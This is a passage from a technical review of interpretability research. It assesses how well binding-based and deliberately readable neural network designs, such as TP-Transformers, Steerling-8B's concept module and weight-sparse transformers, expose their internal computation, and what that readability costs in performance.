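The probe extracted nothing from 88 per cent of mathematical analogies, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", in Llama 4 Scout and 91 per cent in OLMo-2, the two models for which Bronzini and colleagues give this breakdown. For grammatical forms, the average failure rate was about 2 per cent. The researchers suggest that the models' own representations of the mathematical analogies are blank, perhaps because analogies between numbers are rare in their training data. But the results would look the same if the models represented the numbers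 and the encoder had not learned to translate them.

In a second experiment, the researchers used the probe while two models answered questions about short texts. The targets were bundles of the relevant words without binding, so this experiment tested only for a bag of concepts. The translation was much less accurate, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 for Llama 3.1, against 0.24 for permuted activations. While Llama 3.1 wrote its answers, the concepts the probe found became 4.8 per cent less similar to those in the question over all questions, and 8.0 per cent less similar when the answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that the model was losing track of the question. The correlation between its accuracy and the share of question concepts was real but weak, at 0.2.

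Even a perfect translation would not show that a language model uses the designed code, because the codebook was generated at random, independently of the model's training, and a different random codebook would presumably have worked just as well. The probe can show that the information is decodable, which is the first of the four tests of legibility. Apart from a preliminary steering test, the main version of the Hyperdimensional Probe puts nothing back into the model. The role-filler fits to GPT-OSS go further because the model had to work with the fitted vectors.

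Two fairly easy tests could show how much the encoder contributes. Researchers could leave some pairs, such as Mexico and peso, out of its training and check whether it still finds "peso" for Mexico. They could also train it on false pairs, such as Mexico and krone. If it learned those just as well, its success with the true pairs would be weak evidence that the language model encodes them.

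## Networks with binding operations built in

The role-filler fits in the previous section required guessing a network's roles after training. If designers build a binding operation into the network before training, they might know the roles from the start. Researchers have tried this at a network's output, inside its layers, and in a side path that branches off halfway through a language model and then rejoins it. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2024, so its accuracy records are out of date, but its comparisons with ordinary networks of the same period still show the drawbacks of binding and whether it made anything easier to read.

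### A frozen code between seeing and reasoning

A Raven's matrix is an intelligence-test puzzle made of a three-by-three grid of panels containing geometric shapes, with the last panel missing. The solver picks the missing panel from a set of candidates. Each row follows hidden rules. For example, the third panel may contain as many shapes as the first two combined. In *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to process the panel images and a designed code for all later steps.

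The system assigns a random vector of 512 signs to each of five shapes, six sizes, ten colours and 22 positions. Multiplying together one vector of each kind gives a code for each of the 6,600 possible objects. An image network turns each panel into 512 numbers, which should match the bundle of the codes for the objects in the panel. The system compares this vector with all 6,600 object codes and converts the scores into probabilities, such as a 90 per cent chance that the top-left shape is a square.

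A second designed code then turns the rules into vector operations. It represents the number 3 by binding a base vector with itself three times, so binding the codes for 2 and 3 gives the code for 5. To test the addition rule, the system binds the first two panels of a row and compares the result with the third. Another rule requires the same three values to appear in every row in a different order. Binding ignores order, so all complete rows have the same product, and unbinding the last row's two known values from that product gives the missing one. In the largest layout, shapes can occupy nine places in 511 different patterns, and an explicit search would have to consider about 265 million versions of this rule. The vector method makes one comparison with each of 511 codebook entries.

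None of this reduced accuracy. On the RAVEN set of puzzles, the system scored 87.7 per cent, against 87.2 per cent for the best purely neural network in the comparison and 60.3 per cent for an earlier hybrid that searched through explicit rules. On I-RAVEN, a version that removes a known shortcut in the answer choices, the corresponding scores were 88.1, 83.9 and 71.1 per cent. But the researchers trained a separate copy for each of seven puzzle layouts, and gave each copy the correct rules as well as the correct answers during training.

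The reasoning was also much faster than an unrestricted search. It solved 2,000 puzzles in the largest layout in 63 minutes, compared with 10.7 days for the search, and the two methods had nearly the same accuracy when both received the true properties of the shapes. Reasoning is still the slow part of the system. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cognitive AI Systems*, found that the symbolic operations took 92 per cent of the running time.

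This is close to ideal for a reader, since every vector between the image network and the answer has a label. But training could still attach the labels to the wrong things, because the end-to-end version trains the image network without the correct name for each shape. Suppose the network swapped the labels for circles and squares. A rule that keeps the shape constant would still hold, and the system would still pick the right answer, since the candidate panels pass through the same network. Rules that depend on the order of the values rule out most such swaps, but the only sure check is to compare the labels with the images.

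With the product code, the image network failed on combinations of properties that it had not seen in training. This is probably because the code for a red square has nothing in common with the code for a red triangle, so practice on one doesn't help with the other. In this respect the 6,600 products are much like Thorpe's local code, with an unrelated pattern for every object. An encoding that mixed multiplication with addition reached up to 72 per cent on new combinations, but only by giving up some of the separation between objects that binding provides.

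The system's rules were also fixed in advance. *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (2024) describes a system that learns its rules instead, which leaves more of the system for a reader to work out.

### Labels as holographic vectors

A network that tags texts usually has one output neuron for each possible tag, so hundreds of thousands of tags require a very large output layer. In *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021) replaced these neurons with a single vector of 400 or 3,000 numbers. They gave each tag a fixed random vector in Plate's holographic code. The text passes through ordinary hidden layers, and the last layer produces the output vector. To identify the tags, the researchers unbind the role "present" from this vector and compare the result with the tag vectors.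 The network did no better than random guessing until they adjusted the random vectors to make unbinding exact.

The table shows how often the highest-scoring tag from their simplest network was correct, for each kind of output. If a dataset's name includes a number, that is roughly how many tags the dataset has.

| Dataset | One neuron per tag | Holographic output |
|---|---|---|
| Bibtex | 46.4% | 60.3% |
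| EURLex-4K | 73.4% | 77.2% |
| Wiki10-31K | 80.4% | 81.1% |
| Delicious-200K | 21.8% | 44.9% |
| Amazon-670K | 34.6% | 19.9% |

The holographic output did as well or better until the number of tags became very large, though it was usually somewhat worse at finding rare tags. It made the whole network up to 42 per cent smaller. Training was up to six times faster with the largest sets of tags and slower with small ones.

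The most encouraging result for the proposal as a whole is that accuracy barely changed when Ganesan and colleagues let training adjust the tag vectors, so a fixed codebook was no handicap. They had expected an improvement, and suggest that the network's other weights can adapt to whatever vectors it receives.

None of this makes the network easier to read. An ordinary output layer already has one labelled neuron per tag, and the hidden layers are the same in both versions. Even the output vector doesn't follow its own recipe. On paper it is

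present ⊛ (sum of the tags that apply) + missing ⊛ (sum of all the other tags),

where ⊛ is circular convolution. With 670,000 tags in 3,000 dimensions, the second part would add crosstalk about 15 times as strong as a single tag. Networks trained to reproduce this vector learned nothing. The training objective that worked rewards the network when unbinding "present" gives the right tags and unbinding "missing" does not. It never rewards the network for listing the tags that are missing. An auditor who unbound "missing" and took the result for such a list would be trusting a formula that training had no reason to follow.

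### Binding in every attention head

The TP-Transformer puts binding much deeper into the network. *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) treats the vector that each attention head retrieves from other tokens as a filler. Each head also computes a role vector from the current token's state, multiplies the filler by it coordinate by coordinate, and adds the result to that state.

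They motivated this with expressions like (a/b)/(c/d). Suppose the token for a retrieves b, the token for c retrieves d, and a token in the next layer attends equally to both. If the layers contained only attention, that token would receive the same sum of contributions from a, b, c and d as it would if a had retrieved d and c had retrieved b. The network would then confuse the expression with (a/d)/(c/b). With roles, the two sums differ, because the first contains b ⊙ r_a + d ⊙ r_c and the second contains d ⊙ r_a + b ⊙ r_c. A real transformer also has several heads and an MLP after each attention step, which give it other ways to distinguish the two expressions. Binding helped somewhat, as we should therefore expect.

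The task was a collection of generated mathematics questions, from arithmetic to calculus, which the network read and answered one character at a time.

| Model | Weights | Questions like those in training | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 44.2 million | 79.5% | 53.3% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.9% | 54.7% |
| Slightly smaller TP-Transformer | 43.0 million | 80.5% | 52.0% |
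| Much smaller TP-Transformer | 30.0 million | 79.0% | 54.7% |

Some of the improvement came from the additional weights. At nearly equal size, binding added about one percentage point on familiar kinds of question and nothing on harder ones. The smallest version is perhaps more impressive, since it nearly matched the ordinary transformer despite having a third fewer weights.

Nobody had assigned meanings to the roles, so Schlag and colleagues had to look for them afterwards. They took the role vectors of one randomly chosen head on 128 arithmetic problems and sorted them into 20 clusters. Some clusters corresponded to digits in a numerator and others to digits in a denominator. When one fraction was divided by another, the two kinds of role swapped places in the second fraction, just as the numerator and denominator do when the division is rewritten as a multiplication. They found these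 meanings the way people label neurons or SAE latents, by looking at examples and recognising a pattern.

In *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) compared the TP-Transformer with an ordinary Transformer more directly. They gave both models about 1,200 short problems such as (4 + 2)/3 and examined the vectors at each operator. If the vector at the plus sign encodes the sum, problems with similar sums should have similar vectors there. The correlation between differences in the vectors and differences in the results was 0.310 for the TP-Transformer and 0.314 for the ordinary one. When they compared the vectors with the result of a different operator in the same problem, the correlations were 0.122 and 0.167, so the TP-Transformer separated the results slightly better.

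By this measure, the ordinary transformer's intermediate results were just as visible as the TP-Transformer's, even without built-in binding. The comparison is imperfect because the TP-Transformer had trained for more than twice as many steps and was much better at arithmetic, but those differences should, if anything, have favoured it. The test also covered only intermediate results, not roles, which the ordinary transformer doesn't have.

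### Fifty roles for writing summaries

*Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization* (Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2021) brought the TP-Transformer closer to a designed code by giving each layer a learned list of 50 role vectors. Each head forms its role as a weighted average of these vectors. More than 90 per cent of the time, one vector received over 98 per cent of the weight. Training thus produced something like a codebook, although nothing forced the heads to use a single vector.

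The new model's short summaries of BBC articles scored 14.1 on the standard measure of two-word overlap with a human summary, compared with 13.0 for an ordinary transformer and 11.3 for the original TP-Transformer, whose roles could be any vector. The ordinary transformer did slightly better on a set of news articles whose summaries copy more of the text. Human judges preferred the new model's summaries of how-to articles by 59 votes to 43, and its summaries of BBC articles by only 52 to 48.

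The researchers hoped that the roles would encode grammar and the fillers meaning. To check, they trained probes to predict properties of the next word from each kind of vector. The table gives the probes' scores, out of 100, at the last layer.

| Property of the next word | Ordinary transformer | Roles | Fillers | Roles and fillers bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 73.3 | 56.0 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
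| Grammatical relation | 86.1 | 60.8 | 86.8 | 86.6 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 73.3 | 42.2 | 76.1 | 73.8 |

The roles contain more information about grammar than about types of name, but the fillers contain even more about grammar than the roles do. The fillers are therefore not pure content, and someone who read only the roles to learn a sentence's structure would miss much of what the network represents about it.

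The architecture makes it almost inevitable that the fillers carry grammatical information. Each head computes its choice of role from the filler, so any information the role expresses must already be in the filler. The layer then passes on the bound vector plus an unbound copy of the filler, and later layers can use either. The training objective does nothing to remove grammatical information from the fillers.

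The list of 50 roles is also less compact than it seems, because each of the eight heads selects a role independently and a token can therefore have any of 50⁸ (about 39 trillion) combinations of roles. A reader could still label the 50 roles one at a time if each role means much the same thing in every head.

### What a fixed operation leaves open

In Multiply-Add-Permute, the designers fix both the multiplication and the vectors that go into it. The TP-Transformer fixes only the multiplication, which creates three problems for anyone trying to read its vectors.

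One problem with binding vectors by multiplying their coordinates is that the product doesn't determine its factors. If training doubled the first coordinate of every role and halved the first coordinate of every filler, all the products would stay the same. The network could rescale any coordinate this way by adjusting its weights, without changing its answers. But the distances between role vectors would change, and so could the clusters that a reader finds. Restricting a code to +1 and −1 prevents this rescaling, and its codebook also rules out sign flips.

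A slot can also hold more than one feature. Someone who knew the role exactly could divide it out and recover the 64 numbers that each head in the mathematics model uses for its filler, but those numbers might well be a sum of separate features, such as "is a 7", "is the last digit" and "belongs to a negative number". The toy networks described earlier packed features together whenever this lowered their loss, and packing can still lower the loss in a network with binding. Schlag and colleagues found direct evidence of it. A linear map could reconstruct nearly all of a 512-number state from the 64-number value vector that a single head had computed from it. So a filler in this network is closer to a compressed copy of everything a token represents than to a symbol like "peso". The ordinary transformer's heads behaved the same way.

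Learned roles may also overlap too much to separate their fillers. Unbinding a tensor product with the roles themselves returns each filler exactly only if the roles are orthogonal. With separate, suitably chosen unbinding vectors, the roles only need to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Training guarantees neither condition. Park, Choi and Lee (2024), in *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation*, found this problem in a network that stores pairs of items as tensor products and later has to recall one member from the other. They trained it on some combinations and tested it on new ones. The roles of different items overlapped, and the unbinding vectors often failed to match the intended roles. The network had still scored quite well on a standard measure of whether separate properties occupy separate parts of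 the representation, so that measure can miss a fault that ruins the readout.

Park and colleagues fixed this by changing how the network obtains its roles and fillers. Their module assigns the parts of the input to role and filler slots over a few rounds, and the more a part contributes to one slot, the less it contributes to the others. On the recall task, the roles became almost orthogonal and each unbinding vector matched its own role. The module also reduced errors on stories with unfamiliar names from 2.9 to 1.2 per cent. In a picture test, it raised accuracy on questions about single objects from 69 to 99 per cent.

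The improvement on ordinary text was tiny. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, fell from 37.5 to 37.2 on a large set of Wikipedia articles. The researchers showed that the roles were well separated on the recall task, where they knew the correct items, but we can't assume the same happened with text.

### Attention in holographic form

Some designs use binding inside attention to save computation. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, which becomes slow for long inputs. The Hrrformer, from *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2023), instead binds each key to its value, adds all the pairs into one vector and unbinds with the query. A single-layer Hrrformer scored 60.8 per cent on a set of tests with long inputs, close to the best result at the time. It ran 28 times as fast as the leading model and used 79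 per cent less memory than another efficient design.

It also classified malware from sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, with 91 per cent accuracy. By the capacity formula for records, reading back that many pairs individually would require at least hundreds of thousands of coordinates. The network can therefore be accurate without holding a record that anyone could read item by item. A classifier needs only some summary of its input, and the pairs are compressed so heavily for speed.

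*Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (2024) starts from the designed code and shows that a more flexible form of binding can reproduce the mathematics of attention. The construction contains a matrix that can be either random and fixed or trained. This choice matters more for readability than the equivalence with attention, because a trained matrix has to be interpreted like any other weight, while a fixed one can be published as part of the code's specification.

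### A detour through symbols

One can translate a model's state into a designed code at one point, work on the symbols and translate the result back, without rebuilding the model around binding. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B for questions about two numbers of up to three digits. Their method handles "What is 842 mod 910?" as follows:

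1. The model reads the question as usual as far as layer 17 of 32.
2. A trained linear encoder turns the last token's 4,096 activations into a holographic record of the two numbers, digit by digit, and the type of problem.
3. The system unbinds the problem type. If it doesn't closely match any type from the encoder's training, the detour ends here and the model continues undisturbed.
4. Otherwise the system unbinds the digits and passes the numbers to an ordinary Python function, which computes the answer.
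5. A linear decoder translates a vector for the answer back into 4,096 activations. The system averages these with the original ones, and the remaining layers produce the reply.

The researchers trained the decoder in two stages. It first learned to reverse the encoder, then to produce activations that led the later layers to the right answer. They compared the hybrid with the unmodified model, with step-by-step prompting, and with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. The hybrid had no training on addition.

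| Problem | Hybrid | Unmodified model | Step-by-step prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (last three digits) | 97.5% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 2.3% |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.4% | 62.8% | 94.0% | 89.8% |
| Remainder of a square | 65.3% | 3.0% | 22.0% | 3.0% |
| Bitwise XOR | 97.3% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Addition | 99.7% | 100.0% | 77.0% | 1.0% |

The hybrid solved an average of 90 per cent of problems across the eight types it was trained on, compared with 18 per cent for the unmodified model and 28 per cent for that model with step-by-step prompts. The paper's headline figure, that the hybrid solved 24.5 times as many problems, makes the difference look far larger, apparently because it averages ratios to baselines close to zero.

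Even the smaller figure is little evidence of the code's value for reasoning, because a Python function does the arithmetic and the other versions had no calculator. A fairer comparison would be with a model that writes out the two numbers and calls the same function. The LoRA baseline also looks weak, since it reduced accuracy on addition from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. The experiment does show that a linear map can find the digits in the activations, and that the rest of the model can use an answer written back in the same way.

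This is also the clearest test of readability among these systems, because the researchers knew every digit that the record should contain. At layer 17, the readout got the hundreds digit wrong 1.5 per cent of the time, the tens digit 2 per cent and the ones digit 1 per cent. If these errors were independent, about 9 per cent of problems with two three-digit numbers would have at least one wrong digit. Since the hybrid scored 97 or 98 per cent on several types of problem, the errors probably cluster in particular problems, or the model's own half of the averaged activations sometimes compensates for them.

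The encoder here is less likely than the one in the Hyperdimensional Probe to have learned the answers itself, because it is linear and outputs the numbers in the question, not the solution. Its readout of problem types is harder to interpret. For a question about integer division, which the encoder had not seen in training, the closest match was "modulo", with a score of 0.57, compared with 1.03 for a real modulo question. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that the model uses similar algorithms for the two. But the encoder could equally be responding to similar meaning or wording, before the model has run any algorithm.

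The symbols are readable because the task has a short, complete list of them: ten digits, three places, two numbers and eight types of problem. Each new type needs labelled examples and a hand-written function. The record also covers only one point in the computation. Half of the original activations bypass it, and even the full record doesn't show what the other layers do with them.

Llama 3.1 8B is the largest network in these experiments, but researchers added the code only after it was trained, and its own layers contain no designed binding. The largest TP-Transformer that Schlag and colleagues trained on mathematics had 49 million weights, about 160 times fewer. We can't tell from results at that size whether binding in every layer would still improve accuracy in a large language model, or whether its roles would be easier to read.

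## What readability costs in language models designed for it

Researchers have tried ways other than binding to build readable structure into networks, at much larger scale. For example, Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, has 8 billion weights. The designs below use no vector-symbolic algebra, but they show what a language model loses when part of its computation has to pass through something a person can read. The loss depends mostly on how much of the computation has to do so and whether the model can bypass the readable part.

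### A list of concepts before the output

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, described how they built Steerling-8B. Most of it is an ordinary transformer. The addition is a concept module between the last layer and the output layer, which gives every possible word a score. The module rewrites the last layer's vector h as

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

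Each Kᵢ is the vector for one of 33,732 labelled concepts, and each Uⱼ is the vector for one of 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which the model can use for anything the labels leave out. Two small networks take h as input and compute the activations kᵢ and uⱼ, which lie between 0 and 1. The remainder ε is the part of h that the two sums don't reproduce. The makers fix the list of labels before training, and the model learns the vectors during training.

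Because the output layer is linear, every word's score is the sum of contributions from the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the remainder. If "peso" scores 8, for example, the labelled concepts "currency" and "Mexico" might contribute 3 and 2, the unlabelled concepts 2 and the remainder 1. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts are active on any token, so the list of contributions is short enough to read.

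The labels take a lot of work to produce. Guide Labs extracted free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into concepts, and trained a separate model to label about 11 billion passages. To check the concepts, it showed people the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. In 55 per cent of responses, people recognised a single concept, and in 17 per cent they found the words incoherent. Other annotators compared names for some of these word lists and rated the automatic names slightly above those written by people.

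A label applies to a whole passage, so nobody tells the model which words express the concept. Training asks only that the model detect the concept somewhere in the passage, with probability

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations on successive tokens. Twenty tokens at 0.1 each already give 88 per cent. A concept can therefore satisfy this objective by being weakly active everywhere, without marking the right token.

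Two measures push the model to use its labels. For much of the training, the correct labels partly replace the model's own detections, and training randomly drops out the remainder so that the output layer can't rely on it. When Madsen and colleagues withdrew the correct labels early in the training of a test model with 1.5 billion weights, the model predicted text just as well, but a rating of how well the concept vectors matched their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the labels stayed.

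### What the module costs

To measure how much the module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of small model with and without it. One kind predicts the next word in the usual way, and the other, like Steerling, is a diffusion model that fills in blanked-out words. They report that the module shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount over three orders of magnitude of compute, and conclude that the performance lost to readability does not grow with scale.

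The controlled comparison covers a narrower range of budgets, from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations for models with the module, a factor of 31. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets, and at that size the only comparisons are with other developers' models.

Because the module changes the exponent, its effect on loss varies with compute. According to the fits, ten times more compute lowers the loss of an ordinary next-word model by 13 per cent and that of a model with the module by 15 per cent. For the diffusion models, the figures are 11 and 15 per cent. If these trends continued, the readable models would catch up with the others and then overtake them. Madsen and colleagues don't expect this to happen. The module makes up about 89 per cent of the weights in their smallest model and 4 per cent in Steerling, so the small models start with a handicap that fades as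 they grow. The data therefore show that the penalty shrinks over the range tested, but not where it settles. For Steerling, a simple extrapolation predicted a loss of 2.25 and a more flexible one predicted 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72.

The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of open models released between 2023 and early 2025, none of them near today's frontier.

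| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | After instruction tuning, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base model scores about 11 per cent below the average of the other models, which Madsen and colleagues say used 2 to 16 times more compute. That average includes two weak models, and Steerling is 8 to 16 points behind the other four. After instruction tuning, it scores 26 per cent below the average.

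Not all of this can be attributed to the concept module. Steerling was trained on less data, and little of it was mathematics or code. Its makers also blanked out too many words late in pretraining, which lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak, though later training more than made up for that. For the same reasons, the results can't show that the module barely reduces performance.

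The most informative measurement of how readability affects capability comes from an experiment on a model with 1.5 billion weights, in which Madsen and colleagues removed the remainder ε so that every part of the output had to pass through a labelled or unlabelled concept. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks one of four endings for a passage, fell from about 36 to 31 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder, a kind of side channel that *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes as a common way to gain capability by giving up some of the match between a model and its explanation.

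### What the concept metrics can show

Madsen and colleagues also report that four measures of the concept module improved with compute, and they argue from this that larger models become easier to understand. Each measure covers something narrower than how easy a model is to understand.

Concept contribution, the share of a word's score that comes from concepts rather than the remainder, reached 0.88 before instruction tuning. It counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so it could be close to 1 even if the labelled concepts contributed almost nothing. It also ignores the sign of each contribution. If the labelled concepts add 10 to a word's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, the measure is 0.95, although the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2.

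The concept loss, which measures how well the module detects the labels, is 0.002. This is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any one passage, so even a module that made no use of the text could have a low loss. If it gave every concept the same probability, its loss would be about 0.003 with ten labels per passage and about 0.0015 with five. The reported loss is therefore hard to interpret without the number of labels per passage.

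For another measure, a language model rates how well the words a concept vector promotes fit the concept's name. Steerling averaged 3.8 out of 5, where 3 means the words partly fit and 4 means they mostly fit. This is decent evidence about the vectors, since training didn't directly require the words to fit. The measure doesn't test whether the concept is active on the right texts.

The last measure is the linear dependence between the labelled and unlabelled parts, which should be low. It fell with scale in the small models, but in Steerling it rose late in pretraining, fell again, and then nearly doubled during instruction tuning. A fit that accounted for model size and data separately had predicted 0.62 for the base model, but the actual value was 1.55.

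A more basic limitation is that the three-way split is exact by definition. The remainder is whatever the concepts miss, so the sum would equal h for any set of concept activations. The last layer of any transformer could be split in the same way. Steerling differs in that its training encouraged the output layer to depend on the concepts. Experiments are needed to show how far that training succeeded, for example by changing an activation while holding the remainder fixed.

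The module also reads h at the end of the network, after the layers below have finished their computation. If "currency" is active just before the model writes "peso", it may be a reason for the answer or a description of an answer the model has already reached. The split doesn't show which, nor does it show how the network got from Mexico to its currency. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable.

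The module has about 33 concept vectors for each of its 4,096 dimensions, so many of them must overlap, although its makers claim that it avoids superposition because every concept has its own vector. They also confined all the unlabelled vectors to a 256-dimensional subspace to save memory, which leaves nearly 400 of them per dimension. The module provides a codebook and a printed list of activations, and the list means that nobody has to decode the sum of the overlapping vectors.

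### Setting most weights to zero

Weight-sparse transformers constrain the whole network instead of adding a readable part at the end. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at each point where layers read or write.

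Spreading a concept over many coordinates would use up many of the model's few connections, because every neuron that uses the concept would need a connection to each coordinate. The constraint also gives the residual stream special axes, because rotating the stream would turn sparse matrices into dense ones.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when the rest of the network was fixed at its average activations. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

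The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, so the model can close the string with the same type of mark.

A second circuit gives the best evidence of understanding in any of these designs. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 200 tokens they give 0.01, which is lower than the 0.05 from a single bracket in 20. The full model started to treat long nested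 lists as flat, and its errors tracked the activation of the channel that stores the average. An unmatched bracket in a comment could also cause an error. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

This passes the hardest of the four tests of legibility, prediction in new cases, but only for one task in a small model. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even so, the six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. Tracing the circuit without knowing the task would be hard. Harder tasks gave messier circuits, in which a concept was spread across several nodes that also had other functions.

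A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are built for dense matrices and gain little speed from scattered zeros. Many neurons also stop activating during training. Better methods could reduce the extra computation, but Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

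Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowered its loss and made its circuits easier to read, presumably because training had more places to put each connection. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using linear maps called bridges to translate between their activations. Two early trials changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model. The dense model's output moved in the intended direction in both, but more strongly in one than in the other.

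### One weight at a time

A circuit shows what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) looked for descriptions of single weights that hold on all kinds of text from a model's training data. They removed one weight from an MLP layer, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program that recognises such passages.

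They then tested each program by removing the weight everywhere and restoring it only where the program predicted it mattered. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it in the predicted places lowers the loss by 0.008, and restoring it everywhere else lowers it by only 0.002, the program scores 0.8. A program passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a passing program.

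| Model | On the text used to write the description | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, because they have the same architecture. Between them, sparsity raised the share of readable weights about sixfold. The first column also shows why descriptions need to be tested on new text. Even Pythia seemed to have a fair number of readable weights when the descriptions were tested on the text used to write them, but it had fewer on new text.

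Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give a higher range in their summary, 12 to 31 per cent of weights in sparse models. But on the strictest test, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in these models, which were designed to be readable, have no reliable short description. Some of those weights may need a longer description, and many have so little effect that there is hardly anything to describe. A description that passes the test covers only when a weight matters, so someone still has to work out what the weight does in those cases.

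### Restricting where information can go

Other designs keep dense weights and restrict which parts of the network can communicate. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream into two vectors that add up to the usual one. Only attention writes to the first, which starts as the token's own vector, and only the MLPs write to the second, which starts at zero. A reader can therefore tell whether attention or an MLP wrote something, but not what it means.

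They also limited how attention heads exchange content. In the strictest version, each head works only in its own section of the vector. An intermediate version, called Kronecker mixing, lets heads pass whole sections to each other, scaled by a single number for each pair. With six heads and 516 dimensions, a reader has 36 numbers to inspect per matrix instead of about 266,000.

In models with about 29 million weights, trained on school materials, Kronecker mixing raised the loss by 2.5 per cent, and full separation, including the MLPs, raised it by 7.9 per cent. These figures exclude the effect of splitting the stream, because the baseline already had two streams. In a separate comparison, the split raised the loss by about 3 per cent.

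The benefit of separating the streams is less clear, and none of Kerce and Fox's tests identifies a single feature. Removing the attention stream after training raised the loss by 36 per cent, and removing the MLP stream raised it by 9.5 per cent. These results show only that the model uses both streams, though Kerce and Fox take them as confirmation that the streams have separate functions. Filling the attention stream with random word vectors raised the loss by 28 per cent, which is less than removing it did. Yet they argue that the stream has meaningful structure on the grounds that the random vectors did more damage.

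*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that replaces attention with 32 learned vectors in each layer, called prototypes, each with its own channel. A token writes to the channels whose prototypes it resembles, each channel keeps a running average that gradually gives older tokens less weight, and later tokens read from the channels in a similar way. At the largest size tested, 12 layers, the model's perplexity was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a LLaMA-style transformer. Some of that gap comes from making the model faster, since its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Mamba, which has the same speed advantage but was not designed to be readable, reached 26.5.

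A language model rated how clearly each prototype stood for one theme, on a scale from 1 to 10. Prototypes averaged 6.5, compared with at most 5.9 for SAE features from the ordinary transformer and 3.2 for a meaningless baseline. But the same model also identified nearly four unrelated themes per prototype, so most prototypes are polysemantic by the usual definition. Yordanov and colleagues advise treating the prototypes' labels as approximations. Resetting a prototype that responded to women made the word "women" less likely, so at least some prototypes affect the output as their labels suggest.

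Backpack language models, which Gao, Meng and colleagues include in their survey, give every word several fixed sense vectors, one for each of its meanings or uses. The model's output is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words in the text, with no negative weights. One can inspect a sense vector once and know what it contributes everywhere. But an ordinary transformer computes the weights, so how the model selects between meanings remains as hard to read as before.

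### Comparing the prices

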